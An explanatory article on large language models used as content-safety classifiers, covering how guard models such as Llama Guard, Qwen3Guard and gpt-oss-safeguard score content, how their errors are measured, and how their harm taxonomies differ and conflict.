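# Content-safety classification by large language models: policy taxonomies, benchmarks and the cost to general capability

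## What a content-safety classifier does, and the main model families

Content-safety classification is the task of deciding whether content breaks a written policy. The content may be a social media post, a request to an AI chatbot, or the chatbot's answer. The policy sets out what people and AI systems may write, usually with definitions and exceptions. A guard model is a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe rather than to hold a conversation. Companies use guard models to filter their chatbots' inputs and outputs, and researchers use them to score attacks on chatbots and to measure how often chatbots refuse.

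*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) states the common definition mathematically. For a policy p and a piece of content x, the classifier computes f_p(x), which equals 1 if x is harmful under p and 0 otherwise. The same x can give 1 under one policy and 0 under another. For example, many policies count a threat such as "I will kill you" as violent content, but a crime fiction site would need to allow at least some such lines.

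### Inputs, outputs and placement

The input has up to three parts: the policy, the user's request, and the AI's response if there is one. Request classification judges what the user asked. Response classification, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines it, judges the AI's answer in light of the request. The two verdicts can differ. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning. When a chatbot declines to help with a crime, the request is unsafe and the response is safe. Some responses refuse first and then comply, and the instructions for the guard described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) count these as unsafe.

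The output always includes a verdict, normally "safe" or "unsafe". Some guards add a middle value, such as "controversial" in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. An operator can run that guard in strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe. Many guards also name the category of harm, such as self-harm or fraud, from a list called a taxonomy. The output may also include a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags items that score at or above a threshold.

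An operator can place the classifier in front of a chatbot to block unsafe requests, or behind it to block unsafe answers before they reach the user. Chatbots usually display their answers word by word, so a classifier that needs the complete answer works too late unless the operator holds the answer back. Other operators score conversations afterwards. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for stored conversations that aims to send human reviewers as many violations and as little harmless material as possible.

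Platforms without a chatbot use the same models on posts and messages. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests connecting its guard to incoming posts, moderators' review queues, and systems that reduce a post's visibility. It also advises against running a slow model on everything. OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned to miss very little, and sends only the content they flag to the slow model. In some cases the slow model runs in the background, so the user does not wait, and the company can still step in if the content is judged unsafe.

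### Early history

Automated moderation is older than chatbots. Perspective API, for instance, scores online comments for toxicity. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the broader classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. It is a pretrained GPT model with its final output layer replaced by eight small networks, one for each category of undesired content.

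Much of their paper deals with finding examples of unsafe text. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so people labelling random traffic would see almost nothing but safe text. The team instead used the current classifier to score a large pool of real traffic, then selected a mix of random items, high-scoring items and items with scores closest to 0.5 for labelling. About 40% of the items chosen this way carried an undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The team then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

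Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues built it because they found existing moderation tools poorly suited to chatbots. They objected that the tools did not distinguish between the user's role and the assistant's, that each enforced one fixed policy, and that the underlying models were small. Customers also could not retrain the tools and could reach them only through a paid or remote service. To build Llama Guard, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on three quarters of a modest dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Training ran for 500 steps on a single machine with eight processors.

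Llama Guard keeps the language model's ordinary output and treats classification as an instruction-following task. Each input contains a numbered list of categories with descriptions, a statement of whether to judge the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required answer format. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Llama Guard with establishing the pattern that most open guards have followed since.

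### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, the model's layers compute a long list of numbers called the hidden state. An output layer converts the hidden state into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine each token's probability of coming next. A guard model can take its answer from the next token, directly from the hidden state, or from the end of a longer generated text.

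Llama Guard is trained to begin every answer with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token for this model. After "unsafe", it generates a new line with the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning. The probability of the first token also serves as a score, so the operator doesn't have to treat the written verdict as final. This score covers all the categories in the prompt together. To score a single category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and ran the model again, so each category needs its own run.

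ShieldGemma, from Google, works in much the same way with "Yes" and "No". Its prompt asks whether the content violates a stated principle, and Google's *ShieldGemma* model card notes that although the model can go on to explain itself, its designers meant it to run in scoring mode. *Shieldstral* (2026), the report on a guard from the French company Mistral AI, gives the calculation. If z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two answer tokens, the score is

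s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits and ignores every other token in the vocabulary. Equal logits give 0.5, and a "yes" logit that is 2 higher than the other gives about 0.88. Whether an operator sees such a score depends on the software around the model. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that returns the verdict and the category codes but no score.

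To add a classification layer, the developer replaces the model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a much smaller one, called a head, that converts the hidden state into safety scores. Iris Content Guard has one head for requests and one for responses. Each takes the hidden state at the last token of the message, with the earlier conversation as context, and outputs 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category. The scores are independent, so a message can count as both fraud and illegal activity. By default, the classifier flags the message if any category scores 0.5 or more. The model generates no text, so each message needs one pass through the network.

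Classification heads also suit answers that are still being generated. The original HaloGuard wrote out its label as text, and *HaloGuard 2.0* explains that doing this after every token of an answer would multiply the computation by the length of the label. The new version instead computes p_t = softmax(W h_t + b) at each position t and takes the entry for "unsafe", where h_t is the hidden state and W and b are the weights of the head. Since h_t depends only on the text up to that point, one pass yields a verdict for every partial answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard also uses a head that classifies token by token. However, a model without its vocabulary layer cannot explain its decisions.

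Other guards generate reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. It first works through the relevant parts of the policy in a separate channel, then outputs a bare 0 or 1, a category code, or a code with a short rationale, depending on the format the policy specifies. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian make reasoning optional. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, recommend turning reasoning off for filters that must answer quickly and reserving it for audits and policy review. Without reasoning, Nemotron took about 33 milliseconds per item on text with a custom policy.

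The written reasoning helps a reviewer check a decision, but it is not a reliable record of the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. Reasoning also affects the score, because it has usually determined the final label before the model produces it. Ovalle and colleagues found that the label probabilities of such models cluster near 0 and 1, so adjusting the threshold changes few decisions.

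LLaDA-Guard, the subject of *Safety Reconstructed*, is a recent design that works differently from the established model families. It builds on a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in hidden words in the middle of a text. To measure how well each label explains the content, it compares the probability of the hidden words under the label "unsafe" with their probability under "safe".

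### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe (80 of 125, or 64%). The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags (45 of 900, or 5%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nothing would score 90%, close to this classifier's 93.5%.

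Precision and F1 depend on how common unsafe content is. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, receives 10,000 messages of which 100 are unsafe, it still catches 80 of those but now raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. In the random sample of OpenAI's traffic mentioned above, only 3.4% of items broke any rule, so an F1 from a test set in which half the items are unsafe is a poor guide to the workload on a live service. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better to live use, provided that the live content resembles the test content.

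Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through, and two models with the same F1 may sit at quite different points on that trade-off. Ovalle and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which each model used the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items, and they compared recall. Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises performance over all thresholds. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. A model can rank items well and still be badly calibrated, in which case its scores are usable for sorting a review queue but misleading as probabilities.

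### Fixed taxonomies, supplied policies and prompted general models

A classifier's output format is a poor guide to where its policy comes from. A fixed-taxonomy guard learns its categories in training and applies the same ones in every deployment. Iris Content Guard is the clearest example because it takes no policy text. An operator with different rules has to adjust its thresholds or retrain it. The advantage of a fixed taxonomy is that it takes less compute, since the model does not process a long policy with every message.

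A policy-conditioned guard is trained to apply any policy supplied with the content. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's user guide recommends a policy document with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and short examples of borderline cases. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model gave reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies into one prompt slightly reduced accuracy. Shieldstral takes a policy as a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, with an optional instruction on how strict to be.

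Shieldstral's training data illustrate the difference between the two kinds of guard. Its developers paired the same harmful text with two questions, one about a category it matches and one about a neighbouring category, so that the correct answer was "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. For example, a text describing arson is a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for kidnapping. A model that had only learned to detect harmful text in general would answer half of these questions incorrectly, so the model has to learn to use the question.

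Some guards fall between these two types and are hard to classify. Llama Guard takes its taxonomy in the prompt, and Inan and colleagues trained it with a more limited version of the same method: they sometimes deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the correct label to "safe". They also reported success with policies that were not in the training data. Yet OpenAI's user guide lists Llama Guard and ShieldGemma among the "prebaked" models with built-in definitions. Both descriptions are partly right. ShieldGemma's prompt has a slot for a guideline, but its training covered four types of harm, and Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to how the guideline is worded. HaloGuard 2.0 also gets a short policy text with a list of 27 categories on every run, but a policy in the prompt is weak evidence that a guard can adapt to a different one. A guard is adaptable if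 its verdicts change correctly when the policy changes.

A prompted general model is an ordinary language model with no special training for the task. The operator gives it the policy and the content and asks for a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which needed about 5 to 14 times as much computation per item as Iris. Prompted general models use a lot of computation as filters, but they are useful experimental controls because they show what a model can do with a policy without specialised training.

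OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policy-conditioned reasoning where the harm is new or changing, where the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, where a developer lacks labelled examples, or where a good explanation matters more than speed. According to the gpt-oss-safeguard technical report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on how stable the policy is and how much labelled data the operator has.

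### Three meanings of general capability

Every guard model in the established families began as all or part of a general language model. "General capability" can refer to any of three abilities that are easy to confuse. Whether specialising the model reduces that ability, and whether safety classification needs it, depends on which one is meant.

Knowledge and reasoning is the ability to answer factual questions and solve problems. A moderator may need it because, for example, someone who knows no chemistry will not notice that a list of household products is a recipe for a toxic gas. Following new instructions is a separate ability that includes applying an unfamiliar policy, respecting its exceptions, and answering in the requested format. A model could know a great deal of chemistry and still apply the definition of "dangerous content" from its training instead of the one in the prompt.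 Breadth means coverage of many languages and of images as well as text.

Tests do not always separate these. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on MMMLU, a set of exam-style questions professionally translated into 14 languages, so a lower score in Swahili could reflect weaker knowledge or weaker Swahili. OpenAI also notes that MMMLU measures the model as a chatbot and does not directly measure how well it classifies content in those languages. OpenAI tested instruction following separately by checking whether the model obeyed the operator's message when a user's message conflicted with it, which is a narrower skill than applying a new policy.

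Prasanna Sattigeri, who led IBM's Granite Guardian project, told the company's research blog that the team had trained the model only on English data. It nevertheless took the top places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. Sattigeri attributed this to the multilingual Granite model underneath. His explanation is plausible, but a ranking over all 40 datasets cannot confirm it, and IBM still states in its documentation that the guard was trained and tested only on English.

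A new version of a model can also improve at one of these abilities and get worse at another. According to figures published by Ollama, which distributes downloadable models, Granite Guardian 4.1 is far better than version 3.3 at judging whether a text meets several written constraints, but scores slightly lower on general safety tests.

Some developers give up general abilities on purpose. HaloGuard 2.0 lacks the part of its base model that processes images. To build Iris, Ovalle and colleagues kept 18 of the parent model's 32 layers and replaced its vocabulary layer with two output heads, so Iris cannot generate text. It is unclear how much of the knowledge in the discarded layers the classifier would have used.

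### Current model families

The table lists the families that recur in published comparisons, each in its latest version as of December 2026. Several have changed their base model between versions. The first Llama Guard was built on Llama 2. Later versions include two text-only models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, that cover eight languages, and Llama Guard 4, which accepts images. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card describes Llama Guard 4 as a pruned version of the general model Llama 4 Scout, and Hugging Face (2025) dates its release to 29 April 2025. The first Granite Guardian, a fine-tuned Granite 3.0, was released on 21 October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *granite-guardian-3.0-8b* page. IBM's announcement of the Granite 4.1 models describes the current guard as a direct replacement for version 3.3. Google's newest model, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), classifies only images, so the older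 ShieldGemma remains the family's text classifier.

| Family and version | Base model | Parameters | Released | Policy | Form of output | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12B | April 2025 | Fixed taxonomy | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | Meta |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2024 | Four trained harm types, with the guideline in the prompt | Probability of "Yes" or "No" | Google |
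| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | 4B | March 2025 | Fixed policies for images | Verdict on an image | *ShieldGemma 2* |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 2025 | Fixed taxonomy | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", with a category; token-by-token head in the streaming version | Qwen Team |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | October 2025 | Supplied | Reasoning, then a label in the requested format | OpenAI |
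| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Granite 4.1 8B | 8B | April 2026 | Built-in criteria or supplied | "Yes" or "no", with optional reasoning | IBM |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Ministral-3B | 3.8B | August 2026 | Supplied, as a question | Score from the "yes" and "no" logits | *Shieldstral* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 2026 | Built-in taxonomy, optional supplied policy | Label, with optional categories and reasoning | Singh and colleagues |
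| Iris Content Guard | In-house model, pruned | 28.7B, of which 3.2B active | November 2026 | Fixed taxonomy | 14 scores from a classification layer | Ovalle and colleagues |

Mistral AI markets Shieldstral as a 3B model, but the company's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) page lists 3.8 billion parameters. Iris is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a fraction of the network. Its total size determines how much memory it needs, but its 3.2 billion active parameters are the better guide to how much compute it takes to run.

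Fast classifiers are becoming less tied to fixed taxonomies. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) introduce PolicyLM-1.7B, which takes an operator's own policy and returns scores for several categories in a single pass. They describe it as fast enough for live chat, which has long depended on fixed classifiers because models that generate text took seconds per check.

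## How harm categories are drawn up, and where they conflict

The category names that guard models output are only a small part of most policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides the rules of social media platforms into three parts. Labels name and briefly describe the kinds of content the platform acts on. The rationale gives the reasons for the rules, such as user safety and respectful discussion, and lists the expression the platform wants to protect. The details define each label's scope and exceptions. The table gives the word count of each part for four platforms.

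| Platform | Whole policy | Details | Rationale | Labels and short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

The labels and their descriptions make up about 26% of TikTok's policy, 8% of Bluesky's, 7% of Meta's and 4% of X's. Bluesky's true total is probably higher, because the company does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. Majumdar and colleagues instead counted the rules of Hive, a vendor whose software applies six of Bluesky's nine main labels. The other three labels, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, have no published details to count.

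Length is a crude measure of a policy because a long one may repeat itself, but detailed exceptions often decide whether content is a violation, and readers can't work them out from category names such as "defamation", "self-harm" and "nonviolent crimes". In the hazard standard of MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs AI benchmarks, a false and damaging statement about a living person is defamation, but the same statement about someone who died more than 25 years ago is acceptable. Encouraging a user to smoke does not count as promoting self-harm, because smokers do not smoke in order to hurt themselves. A chatbot may not urge a user to rob a bank, but it may write a story in which a character urges an accomplice to rob one.

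### The making of four taxonomies

MLCommons drew up its first list of hazards in 2024. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a small group of authors spent ten weeks on it. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 evaluation datasets, 50 research and policy papers and 10 sets of community guidelines, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They then refined the definitions by writing test prompts and seeing where the definitions failed. A category qualified if the harm was widely recognised as a crime or posed a particularly high risk to society or individuals. This produced 13 categories, of which the first benchmark tested seven.

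Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present version 1.0, which has 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters.

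Users of the standard may leave out contextual hazards that do not matter for their product. Most of the definitions for crimes allow an answer to describe the crime or give facts about it, but not to enable, encourage or endorse it. Llama Guard began with six categories of its own and had switched to an MLCommons list of 13 hazards by its third version.

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 consists of a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations and a taxonomy. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) derived 12 core categories from those that overlapped with four earlier schemes: OpenAI's, Perspective API's, Llama Guard's and the MLCommons draft. Annotators who found harmful content outside these categories could choose "Other" and describe it in their own words. The team later sorted the descriptions into nine further categories, including malware, manipulation, fraud and unauthorised advice.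 These nine therefore reflect the harms that annotators found in the data, and the team reports few examples of them.

Some of the core categories exist for business reasons. NVIDIA separated harassment from hate to match its organisational values, and wanted categories it could moderate separately for different customers. It added confessions to "criminal planning" because a user might tell a chatbot about a crime, and detecting the confession might prevent a worse crime. For the Nemotron 3.5 guard, Singh and colleagues added "economic harm" to the scheme, which includes predatory lending and market manipulation.

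Qwen3Guard has nine categories. Eight apply to both requests and responses, and the ninth, "jailbreak", covers only requests that try to override a model's instructions. The categories vary widely in breadth, from the narrow "copyright violation" to "unethical acts", which includes bias, hate speech, insults, threats, defamation and extremism. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* barely explains how the Qwen Team chose them, beyond the aim of covering widely recognised concerns.

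The fourth scheme comes from Zhejiang University and Alibaba. For *S-Eval*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified the concerns shared by several countries' safety policies and several companies' content terms. They grouped these into eight broad dimensions, then used research in sociology and criminology to divide them into 102 specific risks on four levels. Alibaba's guard model, described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), uses the S-Eval scheme as its default policy, but its developers count nine dimensions and 28 categories. They cite a 2025 version of S-Eval, so the scheme may have changed in between. Each category has a one-sentence description, but the guard's prompt contains only the category names because the model learned their boundaries in training.

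A guard model may not need the long definitions found in platform policies. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with three versions of the Aegis prompt: a list of the core category names, the core categories with rules on what content should not do and what it can do, and a longer list of names that added nine extra categories. Average F1 over four tests was 0.787, 0.793 and 0.803 respectively. After they added examples of refusals to the training data, the scores were 0.813, 0.812 and 0.808. The definitions made no consistent difference to F1, and they lengthened each pass through the training data from 12 minutes to an hour. The team suspects that the general model's earlier training had already covered each topic well enough for the name to suffice.

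That explanation is plausible for familiar harms. However, the test sets came from other projects with their own labelling rules, so a model gained nothing by following the specific exceptions in the Aegis definitions. The experiment is good evidence that names are enough for roughly shared ideas of harm, but it is little help in judging whether they are enough for one company's rules.

### Overlapping categories

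A threat to kill someone because of their religion is violent, threatening and hateful at once. Taxonomies handle such cases differently. Aegis annotators could choose several categories but were told to pick the smallest set that fitted. The MLCommons draft team wanted each test prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that no prompt counted twice, and wrote tie-breaking rules. Under these rules, violence against oneself is self-harm. A violent sexual crime is a sex-related crime unless the victim is under 18, in which case it is child sexual exploitation. Helping to build a nerve gas weapon falls under indiscriminate weapons, but encouraging someone to use it falls under violent crimes.

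Such rules make the results easier to interpret but somewhat less realistic. Much of the danger from chemical or nuclear weapons involves terrorism, yet the team wrote only non-terrorist prompts for that category to keep it separate from violent crimes. In version 1.0, each prompt still has one assigned category, but annotators decide only whether the answer violates any of the 12 categories.

Overlap can also affect the verdict itself. YuFeng-XGuard's first output token is a category label, and the model assigns a probability s_c to each possible label c. It selects the most probable label, ĉ, and flags the content only if

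s_ĉ ≥ τ_ĉ

where τ_ĉ is the threshold for that category. Suppose that the model gives 0.45 to "threats and intimidation", 0.40 to "cyberbullying" and 0.15 to "safe". With a threshold of 0.5, which the developers used for requests, the message passes as safe, although the model has put 85% of its probability on unsafe categories. An operator could avoid this by adding up the unsafe probabilities before applying a threshold. Iris Content Guard does not have the problem, because it scores each category independently.

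### Missing categories and misleading names

Some subjects have a category in one taxonomy but not in another. The table compares five of them, using written definitions where they exist.

| Subject | MLCommons 1.0 | Aegis 2.0 | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Unsafe without a disclaimer | "Unauthorised advice", an extra category | No category | Three categories |
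| Defamation | Own category | No category of that name | Part of "unethical acts" | Own category, under hate speech |
| Political content | Advice on voting, unless it has a disclaimer | "Political/misinformation/conspiracy", an extra category | False information about governments, history or public figures | Incitement to unrest, and extremist ideology |
| Copyright | Part of intellectual property | Extra category | Own category | No category of that name |
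| Swearing | No category | Core category | Offensive language, under "unethical acts" | Only when used to attack or degrade |

Comparing taxonomies by their category names can mislead, even where two schemes seem to agree. Qwen3Guard's "politically sensitive topics" category covers the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information that could deceive the public or harm society. That is much narrower than the name, which suggests that the guard would flag any argument about a government.

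Hate has the opposite problem, because the idea is familiar but its boundary varies. MLCommons restricts hate to attacks on sensitive personal characteristics and explicitly allows people to demean a profession, so "estate agents are vermin" is acceptable under its policy. Qwen3Guard's policy classes insults and offensive language as unethical acts whoever the target is, so the same sentence is a violation or at least controversial. The two schemes also differ on fiction. MLCommons has an exception for characters in stories, whereas Qwen3Guard's "violent" category includes depictions of violence, with no stated exception for novels.

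The schemes also differ in what they apply to. The MLCommons standard covers the answers of AI systems, and a prompt matters only as context. A guard that classifies requests also needs a rule for when a request is itself a violation. The Qwen Team's broad rule includes requests that raise potentially harmful topics. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues collected one human label for each conversation and applied it to the prompt, reasoning that the prompt in an unsafe conversation was either harmful itself or had drawn out a harmful answer. A harmless-looking question could therefore be labelled unsafe because of the reply from Mistral 7B, which wrote most of the responses.

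### Severity reduced to yes or no

Harm comes in degrees, and annotators are often unsure, but most tests require a binary label. Aegis annotators had a third option, "Needs Caution", for ambiguous content. Of the 29,048 human-labelled examples, 15,012 had a majority label of unsafe, 10,196 of safe and 3,840 of Needs Caution. The team counted all the Needs Caution examples as safe in its experiments. Counting them as unsafe would have raised the share of unsafe examples from 52% to 65%. The team intended the choice to depend on the product, since users of a gaming chatbot may tolerate dark humour that would be out of place in a business tool.

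Qwen3Guard keeps a third level, "controversial", in its output alongside "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team calls these "severity levels", although "controversial" refers to disputed harm, not moderate harm. A mild insult and a detailed question about weapons could both be controversial for different reasons.

The method that produced these labels adds to the difficulty. Human and automated labelling had yielded few controversial examples, so the team used disagreements between models to produce more. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became stricter than the other. The report is inconsistent about which mixture produced the stricter model. Each pair labelled the half it had not seen, and items on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. This procedure finds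 items close to a classifier's decision boundary. Some will be matters on which reasonable policies differ, but others may be hard for the model to classify, such as sarcasm or unfamiliar slang.

The third level has practical value. On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 0.914 when it counts controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) and 0.760 when it counts them as safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scores higher, at 0.813 against 0.688 for strict mode. Since the model's judgements are the same in both modes, the people who labelled the two datasets evidently set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. This is a problem for any benchmark whose labels contradict the developer's own policy.

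*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which introduces a competing system, criticises the choice between two modes as too rigid, arguing that an operator cannot be strict about one category and lenient about another. Qwen3Guard names a category with each verdict, so an operator could write a rule that blocks controversial content about self-harm and allows controversial content about politics. The criticism is still partly right, because the operator has only two settings per category and the written output includes no score for finer adjustment.

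### Mapping one scheme onto another

Developers who want to combine datasets, or to compare guards that use different categories, need a table that translates one scheme into another. The simplest tables merge categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* groups the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories, so that each has enough training examples, and expands each category back into its hazards for benchmarking. The paper describes the conversion as "lossy but consistent". For example, if a merged category contains fraud and hacking, a message about fraud gets both labels, and the output doesn't show which one applies.

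Few pairs of taxonomies nest this neatly. When the MLCommons team compared its seven tested categories with 17 other taxonomies, only four of the 17 covered all seven. The first Llama Guard's "criminal planning" corresponded to five MLCommons categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons's "nonviolent crimes" corresponded to three Llama Guard categories, because Llama Guard had separate categories for drugs and guns. A category's name alone is therefore not enough to translate a label between the two taxonomies in either direction.

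One response is to accept several answers as correct. To test Aegis categories on OpenAI's data, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues allowed OpenAI's "violence" to match violence, criminal planning, or guns and illegal weapons. "Sexual" could match sexual content or profanity, and "safe" could match safe or Needs Caution. They report category accuracy of up to 94% with these groupings. This suggests that the guard model usually recognises the general theme, but it overstates how often the model finds the exact category, because a sexual message labelled as profanity counts as correct.

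Relabelling the content is more reliable than translating the labels, though much more expensive. The YuFeng-XGuard team gathered training data from many public datasets and had a large language model relabel all of it under the S-Eval scheme. Some items changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The team removed some of these items and gives a figure of about 10% of the data, but it is unclear whether that is the share that changed or the share removed. Some of the changes will have come from mistakes in the old or new labels. Others must reflect real differences in policy, and filtering them out gives the model a more consistent target but removes some of the borderline cases from which it could have learned the new policy.

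### One answer under three taxonomies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a week of facial pain and a blocked nose, and asks what to take. The chatbot replies, "That sounds like a sinus infection. Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for a week." Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic, and the advice may well be reasonable. The table shows the reply's label under each written policy, with and without "but check with a doctor first" added.

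| Taxonomy | Original answer | With "check with a doctor first" |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons 1.0 | Unsafe: specialised advice | Safe |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe | Safe |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Unsafe: medicine | Unsafe: medicine |

Under the MLCommons standard, medical advice is unacceptable unless the answer includes a disclaimer, which may appear anywhere in it. Annotators must ignore whether the advice is accurate. They would therefore label an answer that gives the wrong dose safe if it includes a disclaimer, and label an accurate answer unsafe if it doesn't. A company that had switched off the specialised advice hazard, perhaps because its product is for clinicians, would label both answers safe.

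Qwen3Guard has no category for medical advice, so advice to take an ordinary course of antibiotics is more naturally classed as "safe". The nearest category, "suicide and self-harm", covers content that promotes or explains dangerous acts, including activities that could cause serious injury. Such advice fits it poorly, although a strict reader might point out that some people are allergic to penicillin.

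YuFeng-XGuard's "medicine" category covers diagnoses, treatment plans and prescriptions that could endanger health and come from someone without professional qualifications. The chatbot's answer contains a diagnosis and a prescription, and the category's description makes no exception for disclaimers. The chatbot is unqualified and the user could still follow the dose it gives, so the danger arguably remains despite the advice to see a doctor.

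The answer could count at most as "Other" under Aegis 2.0's core list, but the longer list includes "unauthorised advice". When Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues wrote a separate medical category to test new policies, they prohibited personalised medical advice and diagnosis but allowed general information about treatments. Both versions of the answer would break that rule.

Each of these labels is correct under its own policy, so a developer who trains a guard on one policy's labels and tests it on another's will record errors that better medical knowledge could not fix. For this reason, some developers build policy-conditioned guards.

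### For and against a shared standard

Singh and colleagues name the lack of a common standard for harm categories as one of the main obstacles to building training data, because every dataset and guard has its own labels. A public standard would let a buyer compare two guards on the same definitions, and would let a regulator refer to an existing category instead of writing one. The developers of the seven-category scheme above add that verdicts under a home-made taxonomy can't be cited or compared with those of other systems. A standard with detailed rules also helps human annotators, who otherwise fall back on their own opinions. Even with training and written guidelines, the Aegis annotators agreed only about 74% of the time.

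Some of the disagreement between taxonomies is legitimate, because laws differ on what counts as defamation, which drugs are illegal and when a person stops being a child. YuFeng-XGuard's policy prohibits incitement to "illegal assemblies", but the same call to protest could be lawful in one country and criminal in another. MLCommons defines a child as anyone under 18, while acknowledging that laws and cultures use other ages, and based its protected characteristics partly on US anti-discrimination law. Annotators' cultural backgrounds can also affect how they apply the rules. All 12 Aegis annotators lived in the United States, and the team warns that their backgrounds may have influenced their decisions in ambiguous cases. Translating the definitions into other languages would not remove that influence.

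Safety standards also depend on the product. According to the MLCommons draft, an assistant that suggests remedies in a doctor's office needs different standards from one that helps novelists, and a service for children needs stricter rules than one for adults. The draft covered only an adult talking to a general-purpose assistant in English, in Western Europe or North America. Version 1.0 applies the same policy in every locale and leaves regional requirements for later.

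MLCommons answers these objections by calling its standard a minimum. It expects some companies to be stricter, and it lets them switch off the two contextual hazards. This works well for harms that almost every product prohibits, such as child sexual exploitation, but less well for defamation and hate, which are part of the fixed minimum even though their legal boundaries vary by country. If a company allows something that the minimum prohibits, a guard that follows the company's policy will score worse on the shared test.

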